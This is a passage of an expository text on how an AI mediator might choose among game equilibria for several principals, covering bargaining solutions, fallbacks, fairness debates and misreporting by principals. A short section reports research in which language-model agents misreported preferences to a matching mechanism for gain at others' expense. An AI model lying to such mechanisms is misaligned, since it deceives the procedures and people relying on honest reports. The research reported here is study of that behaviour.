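| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The sum rule selects waiting two years, which is neither principal's first choice. The minimum rule selects never renovating, because Bob has the lower payoff in every row and his payoff is highest in the last row.

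The scale of the payoffs matters here too. A steady income of $3 million a year is worth 9 to Alice and 4.5 to Bob because she discounts the future less. If the agent rescales the payoffs so that a steady income counts equally for both, the sum is highest when they wait three years instead of two.

Even if payoffs are rescaled, the sum rule eventually favors the most patient principal. Bahmani and colleagues prove that after a finite number of steps, the plan with the highest sum follows whatever is best for that principal, and the others' payoffs only break ties. Any fixed weight on Bob's payoffs only delays this, because the value he places on future payoffs shrinks by a factor of three each year, while Alice's shrinks by a factor of one and a half.

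## Choosing by a bargaining solution

The sum, minimum and difference rules all require someone to decide how one firm's payoffs compare with the other's. Bargaining theory instead starts by comparing what a principal gets under an agreement with its fallback, which is what it would get without one. The difference is the principal's gain. The theory grew out of the study of negotiations, such as those between an employer and a union, but it also suits a mediator. As Radzvilas (2016) points out in *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games*, when nobody can enforce an agreement, the agreements open to rational bargainers are the correlated equilibria of their game.

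Let d_A and d_B be the two firms' fallbacks in the standards game. Along the efficient line, their gains are

A: 2 + 2p − d_A  B: 2 − p − d_B.

A natural fallback to begin with is the mixed equilibrium, which gives each firm what it can guarantee itself, 4/3 for A and 2/3 for B. A then gains 2/3 + 2p and B gains 4/3 − p. Three well-known solutions divide these gains as follows:

| Solution | What the mediator does | p | Payoffs |
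|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximizes the product of the gains | 1/2 | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gives each firm the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for | 1/2 | 3, 1.5 |
| Egalitarian | Gives both firms the same gain, as large as possible | 2/9 | 2.44, 1.78 |

### The Nash solution

The product of the gains is (2/3 + 2p)(4/3 − p), which equals 8/9 + 2p − 2p² and is highest at p = 1/2. Multiplying gains may look arbitrary, but Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, did not start from the product. He started from conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and proved that only this rule meets them all:

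- **Efficiency.** The bargainers do not settle for one outcome if another is better for both.
- **Symmetry.** If the situation looks the same from both sides, both get the same payoff.
- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the agreement.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the bargainers lose some options but keep the one they would have agreed on, they still agree on it.

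In the standards game, the first three conditions are enough to determine the solution. Doubling B's payoffs doesn't change B's preferences, but it makes the payoffs (4, 2) under X, (2, 4) under Y, and (4/3, 4/3) at the fallback. The firms' positions are now symmetric, so each should get 3, which requires p = 1/2. Returning B's payoffs to their original scale gives (3, 1.5).

Most bargaining problems cannot be made symmetric by rescaling the payoffs, so Nash used independence to solve them. He rescaled the payoffs so that the outcome with the highest product of gains became (1, 1). He then showed that a larger symmetric set contains every available outcome and that (1, 1) is efficient in that set. By symmetry and efficiency, (1, 1) is the solution for the larger set, and by independence it is also the solution for the original set.

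In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each measured on his own utility scale. The scales are arbitrary, so these numbers do not show that Bill did better.

If the bargainers can pay each other and value money equally at the margin, the solution gives them equal gains over their fallbacks. If the payoffs in the standards game are in dollars, the firms would always adopt X, for a total of $5, which is $3 more than their combined fallbacks. Each would gain $1.50, so A would end up with about $2.83 and B with about $2.17. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give the same result, and the three differ only when such payments are impossible.

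### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence. Their solution compares each player's gain with the largest gain that player could get without pushing the other below its fallback. In the standards game, A can gain at most 4 − 4/3 = 8/3 and B at most 2 − 2/3 = 4/3. At p = 1/2, each firm gets 5/8 of its maximum gain.

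Their replacement condition is a form of monotonicity. If new options leave A's best possible payoff unchanged and, for every payoff A might get, allow B at least as much as before, then B should not end up with less.

The Nash solution can violate this condition. Suppose the firms discover a third standard, Z, which pays (3.6, 1.45) if both adopt it, and the fallback does not change. Mixing Z with the other standards lets the mediator give B more than before at almost every level of A's payoff. Under the Nash solution, the mediator now always recommends Z, so B's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.45. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the mediator mixes Z and Y, and A's payoff rises to about 3.19 and B's to about 1.59.

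The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in turn violates independence. Suppose a regulator forbids the mediator to recommend X more than 75% of the time. The firms had agreed on 50%, which is still allowed, and the Nash solution stays there. But A's highest possible payoff has dropped from 4 to 3.5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution reduces p to 12/29, or about 0.41. B benefits from a ban on outcomes that the firms were not going to choose. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether A's highest possible payoff should affect A's share even when the firms would not have chosen it.

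### The egalitarian solution

Ehud Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977) proposed a solution that gives the players gains in a fixed ratio. When the ratio is one to one, this is the egalitarian solution, which amounts to applying the minimum rule to gains instead of payoffs. Setting the two firms' gains, 2/3 + 2p and 4/3 − p, equal gives p = 2/9, so each firm gains 10/9.

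Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended this idea to any number of players. They describe it as equal compensation for cooperating. They show that, given other weak conditions, only solutions of this kind satisfy a stronger form of monotonicity, in which no player loses when more options become available. This is useful for a mediator because, under the egalitarian solution, no principal has a reason to hide or block a new option. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, B would lobby to keep the regulator's ban in the example above, because lifting it lowers B's payoff by about 0.09.

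The price is scale invariance. If B's payoffs triple, its fallback triples too, from 2/3 to 2. The product of the gains is three times as large at every p, so it is still highest at p = 1/2. B's gain is also the same fraction of its maximum as before, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not move either. But equal gains now require

2/3 + 2p = 4 − 3p,

so p rises from 2/9 to 2/3. The egalitarian solution therefore needs a common unit for the firms' payoffs, although the fallback supplies the zero point.

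### How much the fallback decides

For the standards game, the Nash solution reduces to the formula

p = (2 + d_A − 2d_B)/4

and the egalitarian solution to p = (d_A − d_B)/3, as long as the result is between 0 and 1. The table applies all three solutions to several fallbacks.

| What happens without an agreement | Fallback | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firms randomize independently | 4/3, 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/9 |
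| A can earn 2 from other partners | 2, 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/7 | 4/9 |
| The firms never match | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both keep using Y | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both keep using X | 4, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving down a column often changes p more than moving along a row. When A's fallback rises by 1, A gains 0.5 and B loses 0.25 under the Nash solution, even though the mediator can implement only the same outcomes as before.

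In the last two rows, the firms already have a convention. Any change would make one of them worse off, so every solution preserves the convention. That may be a poor result if the convention was unfair. Basu, in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, notes that an outcome can be efficient even when one group exploits another mercilessly, since any relief for the victims would make the exploiters worse off.

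Whoever defines the fallback therefore shares the designer's power. A designer could publish the Nash formula, apply it correctly, and still reach any p from 0 to 1 by choosing what counts as "no agreement". The designer may also control what happens when talks fail. If the mediator then recommends Y, and the firms expect each other to follow, the fallback is (2, 2) and the talks cannot change anything.

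### Choosing a fallback when a game has several equilibria

Many bargaining problems have an obvious fallback. If two people fail to agree on a trade, they keep what they own. A game with several equilibria has no obvious fallback, because players who fail to agree could still end up in any of them. Choosing a fallback then means choosing among the equilibria, which is the problem the bargaining solution was supposed to solve.

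Misyak and Chater's psychological theory suggests that people solve games silently by imagining what they would agree on if they could talk, and it models that agreement with the Nash bargaining solution. Radzvilas objects that players who imagine different fallbacks may arrive at different agreements and fail to coordinate. A mediator avoids this problem because it makes one calculation for everyone, but it still has to pick a fallback.

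The disagreement point could be chosen to avoid favoring any equilibrium. One candidate is each firm's lowest payoff on the efficient line, 2 for A and 1 for B. Another is the average payoff across the three Nash equilibria, 22/9 for A and 11/9 for B. With either candidate, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give p = 1/2. The egalitarian solution gives p = 1/3 with the first and about 0.41 with the second.

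The agreement on 1/2 is partly luck. The Nash formula depends on the fallback only through d_A − 2d_B, which is zero for both candidate fallbacks, as it is for independent randomization and for a permanent mismatch. It is somewhat reassuring that several plausible fallbacks give the same p, but in other games they may not. The average also depends on which equilibria the designer includes. Without the inefficient equilibrium, the average of X and Y is (3, 1.5), which is efficient. All three solutions then select p = 1/2, but only because the designer chose that point as the fallback.

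Radzvilas proposes a rule that needs no fallback. The rule is meant to equalize the number of outcomes each player would have preferred to the chosen one. In a game whose efficient equilibria pay (6, 3), (3, 6) and (5, 5), it selects (5, 5), because each player would have preferred exactly one other outcome. If the firms in the standards game consider only X and Y, the rule gives no answer, because each standard is the favorite of only one firm.

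Radzvilas also shows that the Nash solution can produce ties if players consider only pure equilibria. If the fallback payoffs are (1, 1), equilibria with payoffs (17, 2), (2, 17) and (5, 5) tie because the players' gains multiply to 16 in each. A mediator can break this tie by tossing a fair coin between (17, 2) and (2, 17). Each player's expected payoff is then 9.5, and the product of their expected gains is 72.25. Nash assumed that bargainers can use such lotteries, and his proof that the solution is unique depends on this assumption.

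### Letting threats set the fallback

Nash's original theory covers situations in which neither person can affect the other without consent, but in the standards game each firm's choice changes what the other earns. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extends the theory to such cases. Each player first commits to a threat, an action to carry out if there is no agreement. The two threats determine the fallback, and the Nash solution then determines the agreement. Nash's 1950 paper of the same title describes two ways to derive a solution for such games, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation in which the players act independently.

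In the standards game, each firm can threaten to adopt X or Y. The table shows the value of p that results from each pair of threats.

| | B threatens Y | B threatens X |
|---|---|---|
| **A threatens X** | 1/2 | 1 |
| **A threatens Y** | 0 | 1/2 |

A does better by threatening X whatever B threatens, and B does better by threatening Y. If talks fail, the firms mismatch and get nothing, so the fallback is (0, 0) and the agreement is p = 1/2. In this game, then, the fallback the theory selects is not one of the equilibria.

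Threats do not always cancel out. Suppose a mismatch still gives A a payoff of 0 but now gives B −1, perhaps because B has to scrap its stock. If A threatens X and B threatens Y, the fallback is (0, −1), and the formula gives p = (2 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1. A can get p = 1 by threatening X, whatever B threatens. The mediator can offer the same efficient plans as before, but B's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1 because B would suffer more if the two failed to agree.

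The theory also assumes that both firms can bind themselves to their threats. Neither would want to carry out a threat to mismatch, since each does better by matching the other. A mediator that acts for its principals could bind them by accepting instructions about what to do if they disagree. A designer who includes this feature makes threats more credible and rewards the principal who can best endure a breakdown.

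With more than two principals, groups can make joint threats. In *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, every possible group first selects one, and a settlement rule then turns all the threats into an outcome. When players can transfer payoffs, two axioms uniquely determine a settlement rule closely related to the Shapley value, which pays each player the average of what that player adds to the groups it could join.

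Ray and Vohra's (2024) solution still maximizes the product of gains over individual fallbacks, but uses what a group could get by leaving only as a constraint. Suppose three firms can share 12 by cooperating, and each would get nothing alone. They receive 4 each. If two of them could leave together and share 6 in any way they liked, the split would stay the same, because the pair already receives 8. If the pair could share 10 by leaving, they would need at least 10 to stay, and the split would become 5, 5 and 2.

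### Braithwaite's two musicians

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite gave an early example of a neutral arbiter choosing by such methods. In a lecture that he published as a book, Braithwaite (1955) imagined two neighbors, Luke, who plays classical piano, and Matthew, who plays jazz trumpet. Each would most like to play alone, and each can hear the other. The arbiter has to divide the evenings between them. Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains that Braithwaite built on an arbitration scheme by Howard Raiffa. It has three steps:

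1. Put both players' payoffs on a common scale, and define one player's advantage as his payoff minus the other's.
2. Find the advantage that results if one player tries to make it as large as possible and the other tries to make it as small as possible.
3. Choose the efficient plan that gives the same advantage.

Braithwaite added the common scale. He compared each player's most cautious strategy, which maximizes that player's guaranteed payoff, with the most hostile one, which most limits the other player's payoff. He then assumed that both players gain equally by switching from the cautious strategy to the hostile one while the other stays cautious.

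The same procedure works for the standards game. A chooses X with probability 1/3 when cautious and 2/3 when hostile. For B, these probabilities are reversed. If the other firm stays cautious, A gains 2/3 by becoming hostile and B gains 1/3. Braithwaite treats these gains as equal, so each unit of B's payoff counts as much as two of A's. A's advantage is then its own payoff minus twice B's. When the firms fight over this advantage, A chooses X and B chooses Y, so the advantage is 0. The efficient plan with an advantage of 0 is p = 1/2, as in Nash's theory of threats.

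For the musicians, Braithwaite's arbiter gives Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 it gives Luke. The split is uneven because they rank the alternatives to an agreement differently. Matthew prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence. If they fail to agree and Matthew plays every night, the noise bothers Luke more.

Suppes admired Braithwaite's attempt but doubted the common scale. Braithwaite defended the scale largely with geometrical arguments about symmetry, which Suppes doubted would persuade two people to accept an arbiter's decision. Suppes wanted simpler principles from which the scale would follow.

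### Threat advantage and fairness

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected that dividing the evenings according to threat advantage is "hardly the principle of fairness." He pointed out that Matthew has this advantage, and so gets more evenings, only because he minds the noise less than Luke does. In Rawls's own example, Matthew is a drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. Braithwaite's method would then let Matthew play as often as he likes.

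The standards game in which B loses 1 from a mismatch has the same feature. B's vulnerability is not a moral reason for B to get less. Rawls did not dispute game theory as an account of how rational egoists behave. He argued that an arbiter who takes everyone's preferences and positions as given cannot reach a conclusion about fairness, because some of those positions may be unfair advantages.

In a forerunner of the veil of ignorance, Rawls proposed instead that people agree on principles for judging complaints before they know which complaints will arise. Inequalities would be acceptable only if everyone did better with them than without them. This replaces the fallback with an equal starting point. In the standards game, that point is (2, 2), and any p above 0 leaves B with less than 2. Rawls counted business firms among the "persons" to whom such principles apply, although he meant the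 principles for lasting practices, not single decisions.

Rawls kept this view. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's later statement that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time, such as political power, wealth and native endowments.

A practical reply is that a mediator that ignores bargaining strength to protect the weaker firm can hurt that firm by driving the stronger one away. Suppose again that A could earn 2.5 from other partners. If the mediator chose p = 0, A would get only 2 and would leave, and B might be left with 2/3. Both firms would do better with p = 0.3, which gives A 2.6 and B 1.7.

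This reply justifies only part of what the bargaining solutions give the stronger player. To keep A, the mediator needs to set p only slightly above 0.25. With fallbacks of 2.5 and 2/3, the Nash solution sets p at about 0.79 and gives A 3.58. The need to keep A explains the rise in p from 0 to 0.25, but not the rise from 0.25 to 0.79. A mediator could treat outside offers as constraints, as Ray and Vohra treat the threats of groups, and use another rule to divide what remains.

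The reply is even weaker for threats to cause harm. When B loses 1 from a mismatch, A's threat gets it p = 1. But A expects only 4/3 without an agreement, and every plan on the efficient line gives it at least 2, so the mediator can disregard the threat without giving A a reason to leave. A might still hold out, hoping to force a better offer, though it would lose something for as long as it did. Whether a company would do that probably depends on how many similar disputes it expects and how much it values a reputation for toughness.

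### Binmore on fairness and power

The economist Ken Binmore argues in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007) that fairness evolved as a way of selecting equilibria, and he rejects the assumption that fairness and power are opposites. People constantly face small coordination problems, such as who goes through a door first or who gives way in traffic, and most of these have many equilibria. A leader could choose among them, but the hunter-gatherer societies in which humans evolved had no leaders. They needed another method, and the one that emerged is what we call fairness.

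Binmore traces this method to sharing food. Two foragers who do not know which of them will be lucky tomorrow have good reason to agree that the lucky one will share. He suggests that people came to apply the same reasoning to disputes in which they do know their positions, by imagining that they might be the other person. He thinks this is why Rawls's veil of ignorance appeals to so many people.

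Fairness in this sense works only because people enforce it with rewards and punishments, such as the disapproval of neighbors. It coordinates people on one way of balancing their power but does not replace that power. A norm would not last if it required the strong to accept less than they could get by ignoring it.

The rule that Binmore thinks people actually use is a version of Kalai's proportional solution. Each person's gain over the status quo should be proportional to a "social index", which depends on such things as need, effort and status. Let k be A's index divided by B's. The mediator then needs

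2/3 + 2p = k(4/3 − p).

Equal indices give p = 2/9, and k = 2 gives p = 1/2. Any p from 0 to 1 is fair for some k between 1/2 and 8, so the choice of equilibrium depends mostly on the indices. Binmore believes that people absorb these indices from their culture, which reflects who holds power in it.

Binmore also argues that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose the sum rule if an outside agency enforced their agreement, but the egalitarian rule if none did, since anyone who disliked their role could then demand a new agreement. A mediator that two firms can leave at will resembles the case without enforcement, so his argument would support a p near 2/9 if the firms' indices were equal. If a regulator compelled both firms to follow the mediator, his argument would support p = 1.

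These applications stretch a theory that Binmore meant for everyday life. He says the human sense of fairness did not evolve for problems on the scale of a nation, and companies have no evolutionary history of sharing food. The economist Robert Sugden, in a comment printed with the lecture, doubts that the theory describes even everyday life. He says drivers at a crossroads let whoever arrived first go first because they have learned to expect it, not because they imagine a bargain behind a veil of ignorance. They then come to regard breaches of that convention as unfair. Binmore agrees that conventions develop gradually but maintains that fairness norms share a special structure.

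If Sugden is right, the firms' sense of fairness may come from a habit that no bargaining solution takes into account, such as adopting the standard of whichever firm released its product first. Binmore himself warns that people will not accept a reform on grounds of fairness if its results seem unfair by their existing customs. A designer who derives p = 2/9 from a formula would face this problem with two firms used to taking turns (p = 1/2), even if the firms did not object to the formula.

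## How players can influence the choice through what they report

All of these rules take the firms' payoffs as known, but a mediator usually has to learn them from the firms. If p depends on what the firms report, each firm can change p by changing its report. The obedience constraints do not prevent this, because a firm can lie about its payoffs and then follow the advice.

### The lie that pays under each rule

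Under the sum rule, a player can gain by exaggerating its payoffs. In the earlier rescaling example, tripling B's payoffs switches the mediator from X to Y. If B falsely reports tripled payoffs, the mediator makes the same switch, which raises B's true payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers A's from 4 to 2.

Under the minimum rule, the same lie hurts B, because it raises p from 0 to 4/5 and lowers B's true payoff from 2 to 1.2. Here A is the firm with a reason to lie, because it gains by understating its payoffs. If A reports half its true payoffs, the reported payoffs are 1 + p for A and 2 − p for B. These are equal at p = 1/2, so the rule selects that value and A's true payoff rises from 2 to 3. Reporting a quarter of its true payoffs would raise p to 1.

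Neither lie works under the Nash solution, which ignores the scale of each firm's payoffs. But it does depend on the firms' fallbacks, and A can lie about its own. If A claims that it could earn 2 from other partners, when its true fallback is 4/3, p rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The same claim also works under the other two bargaining solutions.

| Rule | p if both are honest | Lie | p after the lie | Liar's true payoff |
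|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | B triples its payoffs | 0 | 1 → 2 |
| Minimum | 0 | A halves its payoffs | 1/2 | 2 → 3 |
| Nash | 1/2 | A claims a fallback of 2 | 2/3 | 3 → 3.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 | A claims a fallback of 2 | 4/7 | 3 → 3.14 |
| Egalitarian | 2/9 | A claims a fallback of 2 | 4/9 | 2.44 → 2.89 |

B can also gain by lying under the Nash solution. If it reports that X is no better for it than no agreement, p falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

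A firm can respond to the other's lie by lying too. Under the sum rule, the mediator compares what A says it would gain from X with what B says it would gain from Y, as in an auction where no one has to pay their bid. If B triples its reported payoffs, A can double its own and win X back. The firms can keep exaggerating indefinitely unless there is a cap on reports, in which case both report the maximum and tie.

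Under the Nash solution, both firms inflate their fallbacks. Suppose the mediator declares a failure if no plan gives each firm at least the fallback it claims, and the firms then get their true fallbacks. If B claims 1.5, A does best to claim exactly 3, because p = 1/2 provides both amounts and any higher claim causes a failure. If A claims 3, B does best to claim 1.5. But claims of 3.6 and 1.2 are also best responses to each other, with p = 0.8, as are claims of 2.4 and 1.8, with p = 0.2. Every p from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium outcome of this reporting game, so the firms still face the selection problem they brought to the mediator.

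A mediator that can collect money could discourage lying by charging players for their influence on the choice. Suppose payoffs are in dollars, the mediator uses the sum rule, and the firm that gets its favorite standard pays whatever the other firm reported losing. If both are honest, A pays 1 for X, much as in the auction described earlier. B could exaggerate until it won Y, but it would pay 2 and end up with nothing. Neither firm gains by lying. The payment cannot go to the losing firm, because that firm would then overstate its loss. If it goes to the designer, the designer again profits from the firms' disagreement.

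Without payments, the mediator could pick one of the firms at random and recommend the standard that firm says it prefers. A firm can only hurt itself by naming the wrong standard, so it has no reason to lie. In the standards game this gives p = 1/2. The drawback is that the choice doesn't depend on how much each firm cares, so p would still be 1/2 if X were worth 400 to A.

### Lying about risk

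Bargaining solutions also depend on the players' attitudes to risk. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and get nothing if they disagree. One values x dollars at x, and the other, who is risk-averse, values them at √x. The Nash solution maximizes √x × (100 − x), which gives the risk-averse person about $33. By claiming to be indifferent to risk, that person would get $50.

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) reviews proofs that, under the Nash solution, if the mediator knows how the players rank the outcomes but not how they feel about risk, each player does best to report as little risk aversion as their ranking allows, whatever the others report. When there is a single good to divide, the result is an equal split.

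If the rankings are private too, no lie is best in all circumstances. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, considers two people dividing several goods under a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The divisions they could reach by starting with equal budgets and trading at market prices, given their true preferences, are among the equilibria of the reporting game. Kıbrıs proves a similar result for trade from any starting endowments, under any rule that is efficient by the reported payoffs and leaves nobody worse off than without an agreement.

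The designer's choice of bargaining solution makes no difference in these equilibria, because the players' lies cancel out the differences between the solutions. This is a reason not to put too much weight on fine distinctions between such rules when the mediator cannot check reports. But the same games can have other equilibria that are inefficient under the players' true preferences. And in the standards game, the firms have nothing to trade, since they disagree about a single number.

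AI agents can find profitable lies, at least in simple settings. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines language models that report preferences to procedures that match them with partners. One of these procedures, the Boston mechanism, fills places from reported first choices before it considers second choices, so an applicant may gain by not naming a popular option first. Some agents that often misreported were very likely to get a partner they liked at least as much, at the expense of others. These agents knew everyone's preferences and the number of places. Under a more complicated procedure called EADA, misreporting often backfired. A complicated rule may therefore discourage lying, though perhaps only until the agents understand it.

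### When no mediator can get honest reports

In some games, a mediator that can only give advice cannot use the players' private information. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study competing firms that report to a mediator and receive private price recommendations. One of their motivating cases is RealPage, whose software combined nonpublic data from competing landlords to recommend rents. In their model, a firm can lie to the mediator, then either ignore its recommendation or use it to guess what rivals will charge.

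Every firm with a positive profit margin wants its rivals to charge more, so it is tempted to send whatever report would raise their prices. The mediator cannot pay firms to report honestly, but it can offer more informative advice about rivals' prices to a firm whose report lowers those prices.

Whether this works depends on what information the firms keep private. Suppose each knows only its own costs. A firm with high costs earns less on each sale, so it cares less about rivals' prices. To get honest reports, the mediator would need rivals to charge less when a firm reports high costs than when it reports low costs. But high costs also make a firm raise its own price, and rivals who expect that will raise theirs. This conflicts with what honest reporting requires, and Dai and Merotto prove that in this case the mediator can never improve on what the firms would do without it.

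If the firms instead have private information about demand, a mediator can help them, but only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. When all firms report low demand, the mediator sometimes tells them so, and this information compensates them for their rivals' lower prices. Even then, whenever sharing information could raise the firms' combined profit, they lose part of the gain to keeping reports honest. Tenants, who are not players in this game, may be better off when landlords cannot trust one another's reports.

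### Making one report matter very little

A different approach works when there are many principals. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015) point out in *Robust Mediators in Large Games* that a lie to the mediator can change the advice that everyone else receives. So it isn't enough for the mediator to collect everyone's report and compute an equilibrium, even though nobody gains by disobeying equilibrium advice.

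In one example, two people can each go to the mountain or the beach. The first gets 1 for going to the place they prefer, minus a small amount, say 0.1, if the second comes too. The second gets 0.1 for being in the same place as the first. If the first person honestly reports a preference for the mountain, the mediator sends both there, and the first gets 0.9. If the first person instead reports a preference for the beach, the mediator sends both to the beach, and the first gets 1 by going to the mountain alone.

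The remedy is to compute the equilibrium so that no single report has much effect on the advice to others. The formal condition is joint differential privacy. Take any principal, any two reports t and t′ that this principal could make, and any fixed reports from everyone else. Let S be any set of possible advice to the others. The mediator satisfies (ε, δ)-joint differential privacy if

P(S | t) ≤ e^ε × P(S | t′) + δ.

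For example, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, changing one report can raise a probability of 50% to at most about 50.5%. Refusing to use the mediator counts as a possible report. Ordinary differential privacy, which protects individuals in published statistics, would also limit how much your report could affect your own advice. That would be useless here, because a driver's route has to depend on their destination.

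Suppose now that the mediator also finds an approximate Nash equilibrium with probability at least 1 − β, meaning that nobody could gain more than η by changing their action alone. Kearns and colleagues prove that a principal who lies, ignores the advice, or does both can gain at most

η + U(ε + δ + β),

where U is the highest possible payoff and no payoff is negative. The proof has three steps:

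1. An honest principal who follows the advice is within η of the best response to what the others are doing.
2. A lie barely changes what the others are doing, so even the best response after lying can add only about U(ε + δ).
3. The computation fails with probability at most β, and a failure costs at most U.

If payoffs run from 0 to 1, with η = 0.02, ε = 0.01 and δ = β = 0.001, a player can gain at most 0.032 by lying. A player might not bother if working out a good lie is even slightly troublesome.

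The result requires a Nash equilibrium for the reported payoffs, and a correlated equilibrium may not be enough. The private advice in a correlated equilibrium can contain information about what others will do, and a player may lie to get that information. In another example from Kearns and colleagues, the first player does not care what happens, and the mediator sends that player to the beach or the mountain at random. The second player gets a payoff of 1/2 for going to the beach and, if sociable, another 1 for being with the first player.

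If the second player honestly reports being sociable, the mediator recommends the beach, and the second player's expected payoff is 1. If the second player claims to be antisocial, the mediator recommends the place where the first player will not be. The second player can then go to the other place, where the first player will be, for an expected payoff of 5/4. The lie benefits the second player even though it doesn't change the first player's advice.

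If a mediator can verify reports, players can't influence its choice by misreporting, so it can use correlated equilibria. Kearns and colleagues suggest that verification is realistic where a hospital can test blood types or the law penalizes firms for misrepresenting themselves.

### A routing app

Rogers and Roth (2013), in *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games*, apply the idea to traffic. Their mediator resembles a GPS device. Drivers may decline to use it, lie about where they are going, or ignore the route it suggests. It works as follows:

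1. Each driver reports a starting point and a destination, and the program provisionally assigns a route with as few roads as possible.
2. The program counts the drivers on each road and adds random noise to the counts.
3. It goes through the drivers one at a time. If the noisy counts indicate that another route would be faster by a set margin, it moves that driver.
4. When nobody has much left to gain, it tells each driver only their own route.

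A driver's report affects other drivers only through the noisy counts, so the noise has to be large enough to hide one driver's effect on the counts. The noise can be fairly small because the program rarely moves the same driver twice. After a move, the driver is on nearly the best route available, and one car hardly changes a road's delay, so many others have to move before that driver would want to move again.

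The most a driver can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of drivers, so making the possible gain ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many drivers. The guarantee can be weak even for a large city. With 100 roads and a million drivers, Rogers and Roth's formula gives a limit of about half the highest possible travel cost, leaving out an unspecified constant. Real drivers would probably gain much less than this worst-case limit, but the theorem does not establish that.

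Better algorithms could improve on this only up to a point. Kearns and colleagues show that in general no method that satisfies joint differential privacy can bring the error in the equilibrium much below 1/√(n log n).

### Why the method fails for two firms

The method requires that one principal's action have only a small effect on any other's payoff. Traffic can meet this condition because one more car delays another driver only slightly, but the choice of standard doesn't, since B's choice can change A's payoff by 4.

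The privacy condition also fails in the standards game if the mediator uses the sum rule. A is certain to hear "X" when both firms are honest and "Y" when B triples the payoffs it reports. The condition then requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, so δ would have to be 1, which makes the limit on a liar's gain meaningless. Adding noise would help only by making the mediator less responsive to what the firms need.

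With 10,000 firms choosing a common standard, the mediator could cap the payoffs each firm reports and add them up. One firm's lie could then change the choice only if the totals were nearly tied, and adding noise to the totals would limit even that effect to a small change in probability. But if one firm's influence is limited to ε, the limit for k firms that plan their lies together is about kε. A company that controls a thousand accounts has the influence of a thousand small firms, so the mediator needs to know who controls each account. If there were only two large firms, they would have to rely on other safeguards, such as audits or payments.

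### The designer's choice remains

Joint differential privacy limits the principals' influence over the outcome, but not the designer's. A mediator that ignores the firms' reports and always recommends X satisfies the condition with ε and δ both zero. Its advice is always an equilibrium of the standards game, and neither firm can gain by lying, but B gets a payoff of only 1.

In the first of these results, the designer did not reliably control the choice either. Kearns and colleagues guarantee only that their mediator selects some approximate equilibrium. In the routing app, the choice can depend on the initial routes, the order in which the program considers the drivers, and the noise. A designer could still vary the initial routes and the order to see which drivers benefit.

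Cummings, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games*, give the designer much more control. They study games in which each player's payoff depends on their own action and a few totals, such as the number of buyers minus the number of sellers for each stock. Their mediator can come close to the best equilibrium for any objective that is linear in the players' actions. With n players, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), so having a thousand times as many players makes it about a tenth as large. *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators* (2015) extends the routing app similarly, with a mediator that also sets tolls so that the equilibrium traffic is close to the best for drivers as a whole.

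These advances are useful because a mediator that selects an arbitrary equilibrium may select a bad one. But the theorems also hold when the objective favors one group of drivers, and honest reports then help the designer favor that group more precisely.

### An option that nobody uses

A principal can also influence the choice without lying, by changing the available options. Suppose B develops a third standard, W, which pays (1.4, 2.25) if both firms adopt it, while the fallback stays at (4/3, 2/3). B's highest possible payoff rises from 2 to 2.25, so p falls from 1/2 to 3/7 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. B's payoff rises from 1.5 to about 1.57 and A's falls from 3 to about 2.86, even though the mediator never recommends W. The sum, minimum and Nash rules would leave p unchanged.

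Something similar can happen when a regulator sets the rules under which AI agents bargain. In the Poisoned Apple effect, one party makes a new AI model available, the regulator changes the market rules in response, and the first party gains at the other's expense even though nobody uses the new model.

The evidence comes from simulations based on GLEE, a collection of 587,000 decisions by 13 language models in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. Researchers used these data to estimate what each pair of models would earn under different market rules, such as whether the parties know each other's private information and can exchange messages. In the simulations, two people each choose a model to act for them. A regulator predicts the equilibrium under each set of rules and picks the rules that score highest on fairness or efficiency.

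In one bargaining example, the regulator wants the division to be as equal as possible, and Alice makes Gemini 1.5 Pro available.

| | Alice's model | Bob's model | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
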